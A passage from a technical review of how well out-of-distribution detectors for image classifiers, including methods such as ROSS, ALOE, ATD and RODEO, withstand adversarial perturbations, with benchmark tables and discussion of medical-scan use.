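Stoica and colleagues argue that PRO's nudge protects mainly against attacks that make familiar images look unfamiliar, while ODIN's protects mainly against attacks that make unfamiliar images look familiar.

PRO helps more against attacks that lower a familiar image's confidence than against attacks that raise an unfamiliar image's, probably because its nudge lowers confidence more on images the attacker has not altered. Suppose an attacker lowers a familiar image's confidence from 98% to 60%, and an unaltered unfamiliar image has 80%. PRO may lower the unfamiliar image to 50% but the altered one only to 55%, because the attacker has already pushed it most of the way down. The familiar image then has the higher confidence again. If the attacker instead raises an unfamiliar image to 99.9%, PRO's few small steps may not bring it back down.

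The evidence is clearest on CIFAR-100 with an attack budget of 4/255, where PRO and ODIN each improved detection under one attack and worsened it under the other. When the attacker made familiar images look unfamiliar, PRO raised the AUROC of fDBD, a score based on the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, from 32.94% to 38.82%. When the attacker made unfamiliar images look familiar, PRO lowered it from 30.40% to 28.38%. ODIN had a lower AUROC than softmax confidence under the first attack (27.76% versus 32.40%) and a higher one under the second (31.36% versus 21.83%).

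On CIFAR-10 the pattern is less clear. PRO helped against both directions of attack, and ODIN's gain against the more dangerous one was less than one point (25.06% to 25.85%). ODIN therefore barely defends against disguised unfamiliar images, even though that is supposed to be its strength.

### The median over noisy copies

Stoica and colleagues published an alternative in May 2026 called ROSS (Robust OOD Detector via Synergistic Smoothing). It adds random noise to the image instead of following a gradient, and it works with any base score. Let $q$ be a base score for which higher means more familiar, such as confidence. ROSS then takes four steps:

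1. It makes 25 copies of the image, adds different Gaussian noise to each (standard deviation 0.1) and computes $q$ for every copy.
2. It takes the median $m$ of the 25 scores.
3. It computes the median absolute deviation (MAD) $d$, which is the median distance of the 25 scores from $m$. A small $d$ means that noise hardly changes the score.
4. It compares $m$ with a gate $g$, the 5th percentile of the medians of held-out familiar images. About 95% of familiar images therefore exceed the gate, and only images above it get a bonus for stability.

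With a minus sign so that higher means more unfamiliar, the final score is

$$S_{\text{ROSS}}(x) = -\left[\min(m, g) + \max(0,\, m-g)\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{d}\right)\right].$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus and is 0.05 in the main experiments. The following example uses confidence as the base score, five copies instead of 25, and a gate of 0.70.

| Image | Confidence of the five copies | $m$ | $d$ | ROSS score |
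|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.01 | −1.90 |
| Unfamiliar, unstable | 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −1.00 |
| Unfamiliar, low confidence | 0.396, 0.398, 0.400, 0.402, 0.404 | 0.40 | 0.002 | −0.40 |

The familiar image and the unstable one have the same median, which exceeds the gate by 0.20. For the familiar image, the formula multiplies this excess by $1 + 0.05/0.01 = 6$, so the bracket is $0.70 + 1.20 = 1.90$. For the unstable image, the factor is only 1.5, so the bracket is $0.70 + 0.30 = 1.00$.

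The gate is necessary for cases like the last image, whose confidence is low but extremely stable, as can happen with far-OOD images. Dividing the median by the MAD would give it a score of 200, against 90 for the familiar image, so it would look the most familiar of the three. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, that ratio had an average AUROC of 39.02%, worse than guessing. The median alone reached 83.73% and ROSS reached 84.72%.

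The bonus matters less than it appears to from the formula, because it only raises the scores of images that are already above the gate. If a hospital uses the gate as its threshold, a scan passes exactly when its median exceeds the gate, so the MAD changes no decision. ROSS and the median alone should then have almost the same FPR95, as they do on CIFAR-100 (69.48% and 69.45%) and ImageNet (48.62% and 48.99%). On CIFAR-10 they differ by eight points (45.77% for ROSS and 53.79% for the median), presumably because the gate was lower than the threshold that accepted 95% of the test images.

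### How ROSS performs under attack

The table gives AUROCs after 40-step PGD attacks, averaged over six unfamiliar image sets. The GEN, PRO and ODIN columns are for CIFAR-10, and PRO and ROSS both use GEN as the base score.

| Attack | GEN | PRO | ODIN | ROSS, CIFAR-10 | ROSS, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, familiar made to look unfamiliar | 72.01% | 81.80% | 69.08% | 78.75% | 63.24% |
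| 2/255, unfamiliar made to look familiar | 56.93% | 73.01% | 52.57% | 78.78% | 64.19% |
| 4/255, familiar made to look unfamiliar | 52.36% | 71.85% | 50.43% | 71.95% | 56.66% |
| 4/255, unfamiliar made to look familiar | 24.07% | 41.28% | 25.85% | 71.62% | 57.69% |
| 8/255, familiar made to look unfamiliar | 26.04% | 55.99% | 24.81% | 56.85% | 43.73% |
| 8/255, unfamiliar made to look familiar | 3.51% | 10.54% | 5.62% | 54.32% | 43.94% |

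ROSS performs about equally well against attacks in both directions, and its advantage is largest against the more dangerous one, which disguises unfamiliar images as familiar. But at 8/255 it is only slightly better than guessing on CIFAR-10 and worse than guessing on CIFAR-100. The best version, which uses fDBD as the base score, reached 58.81% on CIFAR-10 against disguised images. Its FPR95 was 81.99%, so a system using that threshold would still accept about four in five of them.

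The noise also makes detection worse when nobody attacks. Stoica and colleagues varied the amount of noise on CIFAR-10:

| Standard deviation of the noise | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, unfamiliar made to look familiar at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15% | 18.94% |
| 0.05 | 89.55% | 43.85% |
| 0.1 | 84.72% | 54.32% |
| 0.25 | 58.84% | 50.46% |

The loss at a noise level of 0.1 is more than six points compared with the lowest noise level, though they call it minimal. The loss seems to be larger on CIFAR-100. Without an attack, ROSS has an average AUROC of 69.83%, while Chen, Yeh and colleagues measured about 80% for GEN without noise on the same benchmark. Fine detail may matter more in a medical scan than in a photograph of a truck, so a hospital would have to find its own noise level. Computing time is less of a concern, at least for small images, because a graphics card can process the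 copies together. ROSS took 11.4 milliseconds per image instead of 9.6.

### Was the attack strong enough?

The attacks on ROSS in the main tables followed the gradient of the base score. They optimised the score of a single image without noise, while ROSS used the median score over 25 noisy copies. These were therefore transfer attacks, and the results are best read as upper limits on how robust ROSS is.

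An adaptive attack would target ROSS itself and average the gradients over many random draws of the noise, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Stoica and colleagues report one such test in an appendix, on CIFAR-10 with five copies and a budget of 4/255. This attack left the AUROC about 3 points higher than the attack on the base score did. They also found that attacks without gradients could not reliably weaken ROSS at budgets up to 8/255. They conclude that ordinary PGD is often the best attack when the noise is this small, because its gradient is more precise than an average over noisy copies.

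Another explanation is that the EOT attack was poorly optimised. The strongest possible attack on ROSS cannot be weaker than an attack on the base score, because the attacker could submit the same altered images. The EOT attack must therefore have missed some harmful changes. The median may be the cause, since it passes on the gradient of only the middle copy. The appendix does not give the number of attack steps or the number of draws averaged.

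A convincing test of ROSS would use the methods that worked against Ensemble Everything Everywhere. It would replace the median with a plain average while making the altered images, and average the gradients over the noise. It would also take many steps from several starting points, in both directions and at every budget. Until someone runs this test, a hospital should not treat the 54% at 8/255 as a lower bound.

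There are also grounds to doubt the reason given for its robustness. Stoica and colleagues point out that the median resists outliers. That would help if the attacker could corrupt only a few of the 25 copies, but the attacker changes the image before ROSS copies it, so every copy contains the change. Any protection must come from the noise, which forces the attacker to find a change that works at many nearby points. (A version of smoothing that comes with a proof is a separate method.)

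### Detecting the change itself

A system could also leave the OOD score unchanged and reject any image that an attacker seems to have altered. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested whether 16 existing post-hoc OOD detectors can identify such images. They altered familiar images to change the classifier's label and checked whether the detectors rated the altered images as more unfamiliar than unaltered ones.

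The attacks were PGD, the one-step fast gradient sign method, DeepFool (which looks for the smallest change that alters the label), and a masked PGD that changes only one patch of the image but does so visibly. The table shows the AUROC of six of the detectors on an ImageNet classifier, with a budget of 4/255 for PGD and the one-step attack.

| Detector | PGD | One step | DeepFool | Masked PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
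| ASH | 0.19% | 69.99% | 60.88% | 8.49% |
| ODIN | 0.91% | 72.56% | 65.46% | 15.89% |
| Softmax confidence | 4.08% | 70.45% | 60.76% | 22.21% |
| ReAct | 4.15% | 74.14% | 62.88% | 20.13% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 95.23% | 73.33% | 65.11% | 50.99% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.95% | 52.93% | 49.18% | 89.98% |

As in the earlier tests with label attacks, most of these detectors scored images altered by PGD as more familiar than unaltered ones. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that only the two Mahalanobis scores partly withstood the attacks. The plain distance is still close to guessing against the one-step attack and DeepFool, as is the relative distance against masked PGD.

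Lorenz and colleagues recommend that designers of OOD detectors at least run a strong standard attack of this kind. Their experiments do not reach the last level of their proposed roadmap, which covers adaptive attacks and unfamiliar images disguised as familiar ones. The 99.95% figure is therefore not evidence of protection against an attacker who targets the distance itself, as Azizmalayeri and colleagues did successfully.

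Uwimana and Senanayake (2021), in *Out of Distribution Detection and Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, trained classifiers to tell malaria-infected blood cells from healthy ones, using 27,558 cell images. Their detector also used Mahalanobis distances, combined from all layers. Its AUROC for detecting altered images was 99.98% for the one-step attack, 99.68% for a multi-step version, 83.56% for DeepFool and 99.35% for Carlini–Wagner (CW), an attack that searches for a small but effective change. All four attacks targeted the classifier, not the detector. The paper gives identical AUROCs for its two networks, probably because of a copying error.

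A detector's settings can greatly affect how well it detects attacks. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested a Mahalanobis detector on small photographs, once with settings tuned to each attack and once without knowledge of the attack. On one network, its AUROC against PGD fell from 91.52% with tuning to 13.14% without. On another, it was above 97% either way. The untuned figures are more relevant to a hospital, which does not know which attack it will face.

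### Captions as a test for tampering

Krakover and colleagues proposed a detector that uses CLIP instead of the attacked classifier. CLIP compares the image with ten captions, such as "An image with corrupted pixels". The method uses 200 clean images to estimate how these ten similarities normally vary together, then combines them into one score along the main direction of that variation. This step needs no altered images, but the researchers chose the captions by how well they separated altered from clean images. Small changes in wording mattered, since "An image with noise" worked but "A noisy image" did not.

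On a Wide ResNet classifier, the CLIP-based detector's AUROC was above 99% for four attacks whose changes resemble noise, but about 78% for CW and DeepFool. Those two attacks tend to change pixels along the edges of objects, and CLIP is less sensitive to such changes. On ConvNeXt, a newer classifier, the AUROC was only about 63% for both. The published tests include attacks on the classifier but not on CLIP, although Fort showed that a CLIP-based detector fails at a perturbation size of 1/255 when the attacker targets it.

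In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far did test a detector of this kind against attackers who know about it. Their method compares the image with 70 general captions about animals, vehicles, food and other subjects. It summarises the similarities in 43 numbers, including how much they change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small network trained on clean and altered images then uses these numbers to decide whether the image is adversarial.

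The detector's AUROC was between 91% and almost 100% when the attacker ignored it, depending on the images, the model and the attack. In a slightly different set-up, where the attack also targeted the detector, the AUROC was between 76.9% and 86.0%. Mahalanobis distances had an AUROC of 64.0% to 76.8% in the same test. Vashagh and Razavi-Far consider the detector's remaining performance substantial, and it did better than the older methods they compared it with. But at its lowest AUROC, an altered image scored as cleaner than an unaltered one about 23% of the time.

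### Why such an alarm is hard to build

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting altered images and classifying them correctly are closely linked tasks. The proof concerns classifiers that may reject an input instead of naming a class. Such a classifier is robust for an image $x$ at distance ε if it classifies $x$ correctly and either correctly classifies or rejects every altered version within ε. Tramèr shows how to turn a classifier that is robust in this sense into one that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2.

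Suppose an attacker changes $x$ by at most ε/2 to get $\hat{x}$. The new classifier first runs the original classifier on $\hat{x}$. If the original accepts $\hat{x}$, the new classifier returns the original's label. If not, it searches all images within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ for one that the original accepts, and returns the original's label for that image.

The search always succeeds, because $x$ itself lies within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ and the original accepts it. The search might find another image $x'$ first, but $x'$ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from $x$. Within that distance, the original never accepts an image and gives it the wrong label, so the answer is correct. The same argument shows that a code that can detect a certain number of transmission errors can correct half as many.

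This classifier is too slow to run because it would have to search every image within ε/2, but the theorem is useful for checking published claims. Tramèr argues that a lack of training data, not of computing power, limits how robust classifiers are, so a slow classifier that easily beat the best known ones would be almost as surprising as a fast one. The results claimed for 12 of 14 published detectors implied that such a classifier exists.

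One was the Mahalanobis detector that the malaria study used. Its reported results on CIFAR-10 implied at least 81% accuracy with rejection at 20/255. That would imply a classifier with 81% accuracy at 10/255, when the best known classifier reached 59%. Tramèr attributes most of these claims to tests without adaptive attacks, and later attacks broke several of the detectors. AUROC alone is not enough for this check, so detector designers should also report error rates at a fixed threshold.

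The theorem also applies when the labels are "familiar" and "unfamiliar". Suppose a hospital adds a tampering alarm to its OOD detector, and every scan altered by up to 8/255 either gets the right verdict or sets off the alarm. The same slow search would then give an OOD detector that withstands changes of up to 4/255 without an alarm. On CIFAR-10, the best version of ROSS has an AUROC of about 75% at 4/255, even against an attack that did not target it directly. A nearly perfect alarm at 8/255 would therefore be a much bigger advance than it sounds, and a hospital should ask how hard anyone has tried to evade it.

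## Training on attacked outliers

Post-hoc methods can only use what the classifier has already learned. A hospital or supplier that can retrain the classifier can add unfamiliar images to the training data and alter them as an attacker would. This approach combines two older techniques, outlier exposure and adversarial training.

### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018, adds a second set of training images that belong to none of the classifier's classes. The classifier still learns the correct labels of the familiar images, but on these outliers it learns to give each of its $K$ classes the same probability, $1/K$. The loss for an outlier $x$ is

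$$L_{\text{uniform}}(x) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x).$$

With ten classes, this loss is lowest, at 2.30, when the classifier gives each class a probability of 10%. It rises to 4.15 if one class gets 91% and the others get 1% each. Training with this loss teaches the classifier to be unconfident on images outside its classes, which makes softmax confidence a better OOD score.

How much this helps depends on the outliers. Chen and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection of small web pictures. Averaged over six unfamiliar sets, the AUROC rose from 91.6% to 98.5%, and the FPR95 fell from 51.7% to 4.5%. Meinke and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with outliers from OpenImages, another large photograph collection. Its AUROC against SVHN's house numbers rose from 81.9% to 92.3%, but against the near-OOD images of CIFAR-10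 it barely changed, going from 77.7% to 77.4%. With Tiny Images as the outliers, the AUROC against CIFAR-10 reached 83.9%. Tiny Images closely resembles the CIFAR datasets because it originally contained their photographs, which researchers have to remove before training.

Outlier exposure alone hardly protects against attack. When Chen and colleagues altered both familiar and unfamiliar images by 1/255, the AUROC of their CIFAR-10 detector fell from 98.5% to 25.1%. Outlier exposure lowers the detector's confidence on the outliers it trains on, but an attacker can still find a small change to an outlier that makes confidence high.

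### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, in the form that Madry and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a classifier on altered images. At each step, the training program runs PGD against the current classifier to find the change within the budget that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the classifier's weights to lower the loss on the altered image. For familiar images $x$ with correct labels $y$, the objective is

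$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{in}}}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\big[-\log p_y(x+\delta)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $P_{\text{in}}$ for the familiar training data and $\delta$ for the attacker's change, which can move no pixel by more than ε.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider adversarial training and its variants the most effective defence for class labels, but it is not enough for OOD detection. They adversarially trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 alone, with a budget of 8/255, and used softmax confidence as the score. The AUROC was 73.5% without an attack, 44.2% when they attacked only the OOD images, and 17.4% when they attacked the in-distribution images too.

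Adversarial training on familiar images can leave a detector open to attack, mainly because the training never includes an unfamiliar image. Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs assigns 60% confidence to its label for a photograph of a fox. Adversarial training on cats and dogs teaches it to label altered images of those animals correctly, but nothing in the training objective prevents a small change to the fox image from raising that confidence to 99%. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also blame the fact that adversarial training reduces accuracy, because they expect accurate classifiers to be better detectors. That explanation is weaker, since Krumpl and colleagues found no such benefit from higher accuracy in their ImageNet tests.

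### ALOE

Chen and colleagues combined the two techniques in ALOE (adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure), which attacks both the familiar images and the outliers during training:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{in}}} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\big[-\log p_y(x+\delta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{out}}} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_{\text{uniform}}(x+\delta)$$

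The first term is ordinary adversarial training. Its inner maximum occurs at the change that most reduces the probability of the correct class, so minimising the term keeps confidence high on altered familiar images and prevents false alarms. The second term applies the same idea to the outliers $P_{\text{out}}$. Its inner maximum occurs at the change that moves the class probabilities furthest from equal, so minimising the term keeps confidence low on disguised unfamiliar images. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the outliers, and Chen and colleagues used 0.5.

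Suppose an attack lowers the model's confidence in the correct class of a familiar image from 90% to 50%, which raises the image's loss from 0.11 to 0.69. Another attack raises the model's confidence on an outlier to 91%, which gives a loss of 4.15. With the outlier's loss weighted by 0.5, the total is 0.69 + 0.5 × 4.15 = 2.77. The lowest possible total is 1.15, because the outlier's loss cannot fall below 2.30.

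Chen and colleagues compared ALOE with simpler versions. The table gives AUROCs averaged over six unfamiliar datasets, with an attack of size 1/255 on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 10.3% | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 98.5% | 25.1% | 87.7% | 2.9% |
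| Attacked ID images only | 87.2% | 66.7% | 71.8% | 41.3% |
| Attacked ID images, unaltered outliers | 97.8% | 78.4% | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| ALOE | 98.3% | 91.3% | 83.7% | 61.2% |

Attacking the outliers during training added 13 points on CIFAR-10 compared with leaving them unaltered. But a detector with a high AUROC can still make many errors at a fixed threshold. Under attack, ALOE had an FPR95 of 54.0% on CIFAR-10 and 92.0% on CIFAR-100. On German traffic signs, its FPR95 under attack was only 0.7%, compared with 97.6% for the ordinary classifier, but the unfamiliar images in that test, such as textures and indoor scenes, look nothing like traffic signs.

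RATIO, a 2020 method, uses the same objective but limits the overall length of the change rather than the change to each pixel. An attacker under that limit can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

### ALOE at a larger budget

Chen and colleagues used no attack budget above 4/255. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained ALOE and several alternatives on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and attacked them with the same budget. One alternative was helper-based adversarial training (HAT), a form of adversarial training that uses no outliers and loses less accuracy than the standard version. The AUROCs below all use softmax confidence as the score and are averaged over eight unfamiliar datasets.

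| Training | No attack | OOD attacked | ID attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked ID images only | 73.5% | 44.2% | 46.2% | 17.4% |
| HAT | 77.0% | 54.8% | 56.0% | 32.5% |
| Attacked ID images, unaltered outliers | 78.0% | 52.7% | 54.4% | 28.5% |
| ALOE | 84.3% | 53.8% | 66.4% | 28.7% |

ALOE scored well below chance when the attacker altered both familiar and unfamiliar images. It scored only slightly above chance against the more dangerous attack, which disguises unfamiliar images as familiar ones. Training on attacked outliers should help most against that attack, yet ALOE scored only about one point higher than a detector trained on unaltered outliers, and HAT, which saw no outliers in training, scored slightly higher than ALOE. These attacks took only ten steps, so a longer attack might lower the scores further.

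The two groups also report different results for ALOE on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. With both sets attacked, Chen and colleagues measured 75.5% and Azizmalayeri and colleagues 37.3%. The figures are not directly comparable, because the groups used different unfamiliar sets and the second had trained for a larger budget. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that ALOE works only if the training outliers closely resemble the images the detector will receive, which they say is usually not the case.

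### ACET and ATOM

Two other methods, ACET and ATOM, attack only the outliers during training. Hein and colleagues published ACET with their proof about confidence far from the data. It trains on unaltered familiar images and lowers the highest confidence that an attacker can reach near each outlier. ATOM, from the same five researchers as ALOE, also selects which outliers to train on. Since neither method attacks familiar images, neither trains the detector to resist attacks that cause false alarms.

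*ATOM* (2020) uses outlier mining, which selects the outliers closest to the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images. Most outliers in a large collection are easy to reject, so they have little influence on that boundary. Suppose familiar images have OOD scores up to 2 and most outliers score above 8. A detector that accepts everything below 5 makes no errors on these images, but it would also accept a new disease that scores 4. If training concentrates on the few outliers that score around 3, the boundary has to move below 3. Attacking those outliers during training pushes the boundary further away from them, so a small change cannot make the detector accept them.

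The published ATOM models seemed almost perfectly robust to attacks with a budget of 8/255. Meinke and colleagues attacked them again with a budget of only 0.01, about a third as large, and altered only the OOD images. A simple PGD attack is unreliable here because the training makes confidence almost constant around outliers, which masks the gradient. Meinke and colleagues therefore started from several points, including a lower-contrast version of the image, and ran attacks of up to 500 steps. They also used Square Attack, which needs no gradients, with 5,000 queries per image.

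| Published model | Near set, no attack | Near set, attack | SVHN, no attack | SVHN, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 14.4% | 99.6% | 8.6% |
| ACET, CIFAR-10 | 91.2% | 80.5% | 95.3% | 87.6% |
| ATOM, CIFAR-100 | 64.3% | 0.2% | 93.6% | 0.2% |
| ACET, CIFAR-100 | 79.8% | 0.2% | 90.2% | 0.0% |

(The near set is CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 models and CIFAR-10 for the CIFAR-100 models.)

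Three of the four models had almost no robustness, but ACET on CIFAR-10 withstood the attack well. When Meinke and colleagues retrained ACET and ATOM models with OpenImages as the outliers and a different network, ACET on CIFAR-10 fell to 4.0% against the near set, while ATOM on CIFAR-100 kept 50.3% against the near set and 67.0% against SVHN. That ATOM model classified only 68.3% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 77.4% for an ordinary classifier. Its FPR95 against attacked SVHN images was 97.4%, so a system using that threshold would still accept nearly all of them. Meinke and colleagues report that either method can produce a robust model in one case and a model with almost no robustness in another, and they think a better attack might lower the remaining figures too.

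Azizmalayeri and colleagues also attacked ATOM, using 100 steps of PGD at 8/255. Its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 72.8% when they altered only the OOD images. The published CIFAR-100 model had done far worse under the smaller but more varied attack of Meinke and colleagues. The two studies used different OOD datasets and perhaps different trained models, but PGD may also have missed harmful changes because of the flat gradients.

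### Generating outliers as features

ATD (adversarially trained discriminator), which Azizmalayeri and colleagues proposed after these tests, adds artificial outliers to the real ones. It has three networks. A feature extractor $f$, trained beforehand with HAT, turns an image into a feature vector. A generator $G$ turns random numbers $u$ into artificial feature vectors. A discriminator $D$ then takes any feature vector and returns the probability that it came from a familiar image. The objective is

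$$\begin{aligned}\min_G \max_D\;\; & \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{in}}} \log \min_{\delta} D(f(x+\delta)) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{out}}} \log\big(1-\max_{\delta} D(f(x+\delta))\big) \\ & + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{u} \log\big(1-D(G(u))\big),\end{aligned}$$

where each $\delta$ stays within the budget and $\alpha$ is 0.5.

The first term trains the discriminator to accept familiar images even when an attacker has altered them to look unfamiliar. The second trains it to reject real outliers, here photographs of food, even when an attacker has disguised them. The third trains it to reject artificial features from a generator, while the generator learns to produce features that the discriminator accepts. The generator therefore keeps supplying difficult outliers as the discriminator improves. It produces features rather than images because features have far fewer dimensions and are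 easier to generate well.

Only the real images are attacked during training. The artificial features already move towards whatever the discriminator accepts, and attacking them as well made detection worse. The robust feature extractor is essential. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced it with one trained in the ordinary way, the AUROC with both sets attacked fell from 69.3% to 2.9%.

The 69.3% is an average over eight unfamiliar sets, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and a perturbation limit of 8/255. When the attacker altered only the OOD images, the average was 86.2%, compared with 53.8% for ALOE. AutoAttack lowered these figures by less than one percentage point.

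Performance on near-OOD images is well below the average. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar set, the AUROC was 64.1% when only the OOD images were attacked and 38.0% when both sets were. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the same result, 37.1%, from a later test that used 1,000 attack steps on both sets. The gap between 69.3% and 37.1% therefore comes mainly from the choice of unfamiliar images. A hospital that is worried about a new disease appearing in images from its usual scanner should give more weight to the lower figure.

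### Making outliers from familiar images

RODEO (robust outlier detection via exposing adaptive out-of-distribution samples) makes its training outliers from the familiar images. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues argue that useful outliers should be varied and close to the familiar data, but belong to a different category.

A one-dimensional version of their proof shows why closeness matters. Suppose a single number describes each image. The number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 for familiar images and 4 for the unfamiliar images the system will encounter. An attacker can move the number by 0.5.

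| Mean of the training outliers | Best threshold on the training data | Unfamiliar images accepted, no attack | Unfamiliar images accepted, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 8 | 4 | 50.0% | 69.1% |

Training outliers that are too easy to detect lead to a threshold that is too loose, and the attack makes the resulting errors worse. Variety also matters, because if all the outliers lie on one side of the familiar data, a detector can separate them with a straight boundary and still accept everything on the other side.

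RODEO creates its outliers in four steps:

1. It looks up words close in meaning to the name of a familiar class and drops any that CLIP places too close to that name. It adds descriptions of damage, such as "a photo of a broken X".
2. It adds noise to a familiar image and gives the result to a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, CLIP steers the image towards one of the chosen descriptions.
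3. It discards images that CLIP still considers too similar to the familiar class.
4. It trains a classifier on the familiar classes plus one extra class for the outliers, and attacks all the images during training with ten steps of PGD. The OOD score is the output for the extra class.

Because the process starts from a noisy version of a real image, the outlier often keeps the original style and layout. The amount of noise is random, so some outliers differ only slightly from the original and others a lot.

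Mirzaei and colleagues compared RODEO with ATD on CIFAR-10, using an attack of 8/255 on both familiar and unfamiliar images:

| Unfamiliar images | ATD, no attack | ATD, attack | RODEO, no attack | RODEO, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 99.7% | 92.8% | 99.5% | 88.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.8% | 89.3% | 96.9% | 83.1% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 96.0% | 68.1% | 99.0% | 85.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 88.0% | 46.1% | 85.1% | 46.3% |
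| CIFAR-100 | 82.0% | 37.1% | 75.6% | 37.8% |

RODEO has a higher average than ATD under attack, but it is no better on the near-OOD images of CIFAR-100 and worse on them without an attack. The paper's overall averages, 69.5% for RODEO and 68.4% for ATD, understate the difference because only RODEO's includes CIFAR-100. Over the eight sets that exclude CIFAR-100, RODEO averages 73.5% and ATD 68.4%. RODEO's advantage is larger when CIFAR-100 is the familiar set, with averages of 69.1% for RODEO and 53.6% for ATD.

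### Tests on medical images

Mirzaei and colleagues also tested RODEO on four sets of medical images. In each test, they treated one class, such as healthy scans, as familiar and the others as unfamiliar, then averaged the results over the choice of familiar class. The attack altered both familiar and unfamiliar images by up to 2/255. To find out whether generated outliers worked better than ordinary photographs, they also trained the same detector with ImageNet photographs as outliers.

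| Images | ImageNet outliers, no attack | ImageNet outliers, attack | RODEO, no attack | RODEO, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head CT | 61.8% | 1.3% | 87.3% | 68.6% |
| Brain MRI | 69.3% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 68.4% |
| Brain MRI, second collection | 71.8% | 22.1% | 89.0% | 67.0% |
| Chest images, COVID-19 | 62.7% | 23.4% | 79.6% | 58.3% |

Photographs of animals and objects were almost useless as outliers for head CT and the first brain MRI set under attack. On CIFAR-10, however, ImageNet outliers gave 69.3% under attack, and RODEO's generated outliers gave 70.2%. Generated outliers therefore add little when suitable photographs already exist, but they help a great deal when the familiar images look nothing like public photographs.

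A larger image generator does not solve the problem by itself. Dream-OOD, which uses a model trained on five billion images, reached only 1.2% on attacked head CT scans. Mirzaei and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to produce images in a different style, which makes them far OOD. RODEO also failed on photographs of industrial products with defects, where its AUROC fell from 61.5% to 14.9% under attack.

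The medical results are the strongest evidence in this group of methods that training can protect a detector on scans, but the remaining error is large. The best AUROC under attack was 68.6%, even though the attack budget was a quarter of the usual 8/255. The attack altered both sets, whereas a dishonest clinic could alter only its own scans, so the AUROC in that case is probably higher. Mirzaei and colleagues measured only AUROC, so it is unclear how many disguised scans a hospital would accept at a fixed threshold.

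RODEO would be harder to attack without access to the model's weights. Under a query attack, its AUROC fell by less than five points on each of the four sets.

### What the training costs

Robust training usually makes detection worse on unaltered images. The clearest comparison is RODEO with and without attacks during training, because the outliers stay the same:

| Familiar images | Trained without attacks: no attack | Trained without attacks: attack | Trained with attacks: no attack | Trained with attacks: attack |
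|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head CT | 96.1% | 0.0% | 87.3% | 68.6% |
| Chest images, COVID-19 | 89.2% | 0.0% | 79.6% | 58.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (against CIFAR-100) | 83.0% | 0.0% | 75.6% | 37.8% |

Protecting the hospital's detector against attack lowers its AUROC on unaltered scans by seven to ten points. Specialised detectors without robust training do even better on such scans. PatchCore, for example, reached 98.5% on head CT, although an attack reduced it to 1.3%. Mirzaei and colleagues consider a slight loss acceptable where robustness is crucial. On head CT, however, the protection raises the chance that an unfamiliar scan scores as more familiar than a familiar one from about 4% to 13%, which is hard to call slight for a hospital that is never attacked.

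The classifier may also make more mistakes in its main task. With ALOE at a budget of 1/255, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.3% to 71.6% on CIFAR-100. Larger budgets can reduce accuracy further. A hospital could avoid this loss by keeping its ordinary classifier for diagnosis and training a separate network as the detector, but it would then have to run both.

Training also takes longer. With ten PGD steps, each image requires ten gradients to alter it and one more to update the weights, so each pass through the data takes about 11 times as much computation. ATD took five hours to train on one consumer graphics card, plus about nine for its feature extractor. For RODEO, generating 1,000 high-resolution outliers took an hour on a faster card, and training for the CIFAR tests took around 16 hours. These times are manageable for a supplier, but they grow quickly with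 image size and the number of training images. Meinke and colleagues found it infeasible to train ACET and ATOM at ImageNet resolution. After training, the detector needs no more computation per scan than an ordinary network of the same size.

### What a hospital could use as outliers

Public photographs are the easiest outliers to obtain, but the head CT and brain MRI results suggest that they offer little protection. Large collections can also be withdrawn. Much of the early work relied on 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators later withdrew because of offensive labels.

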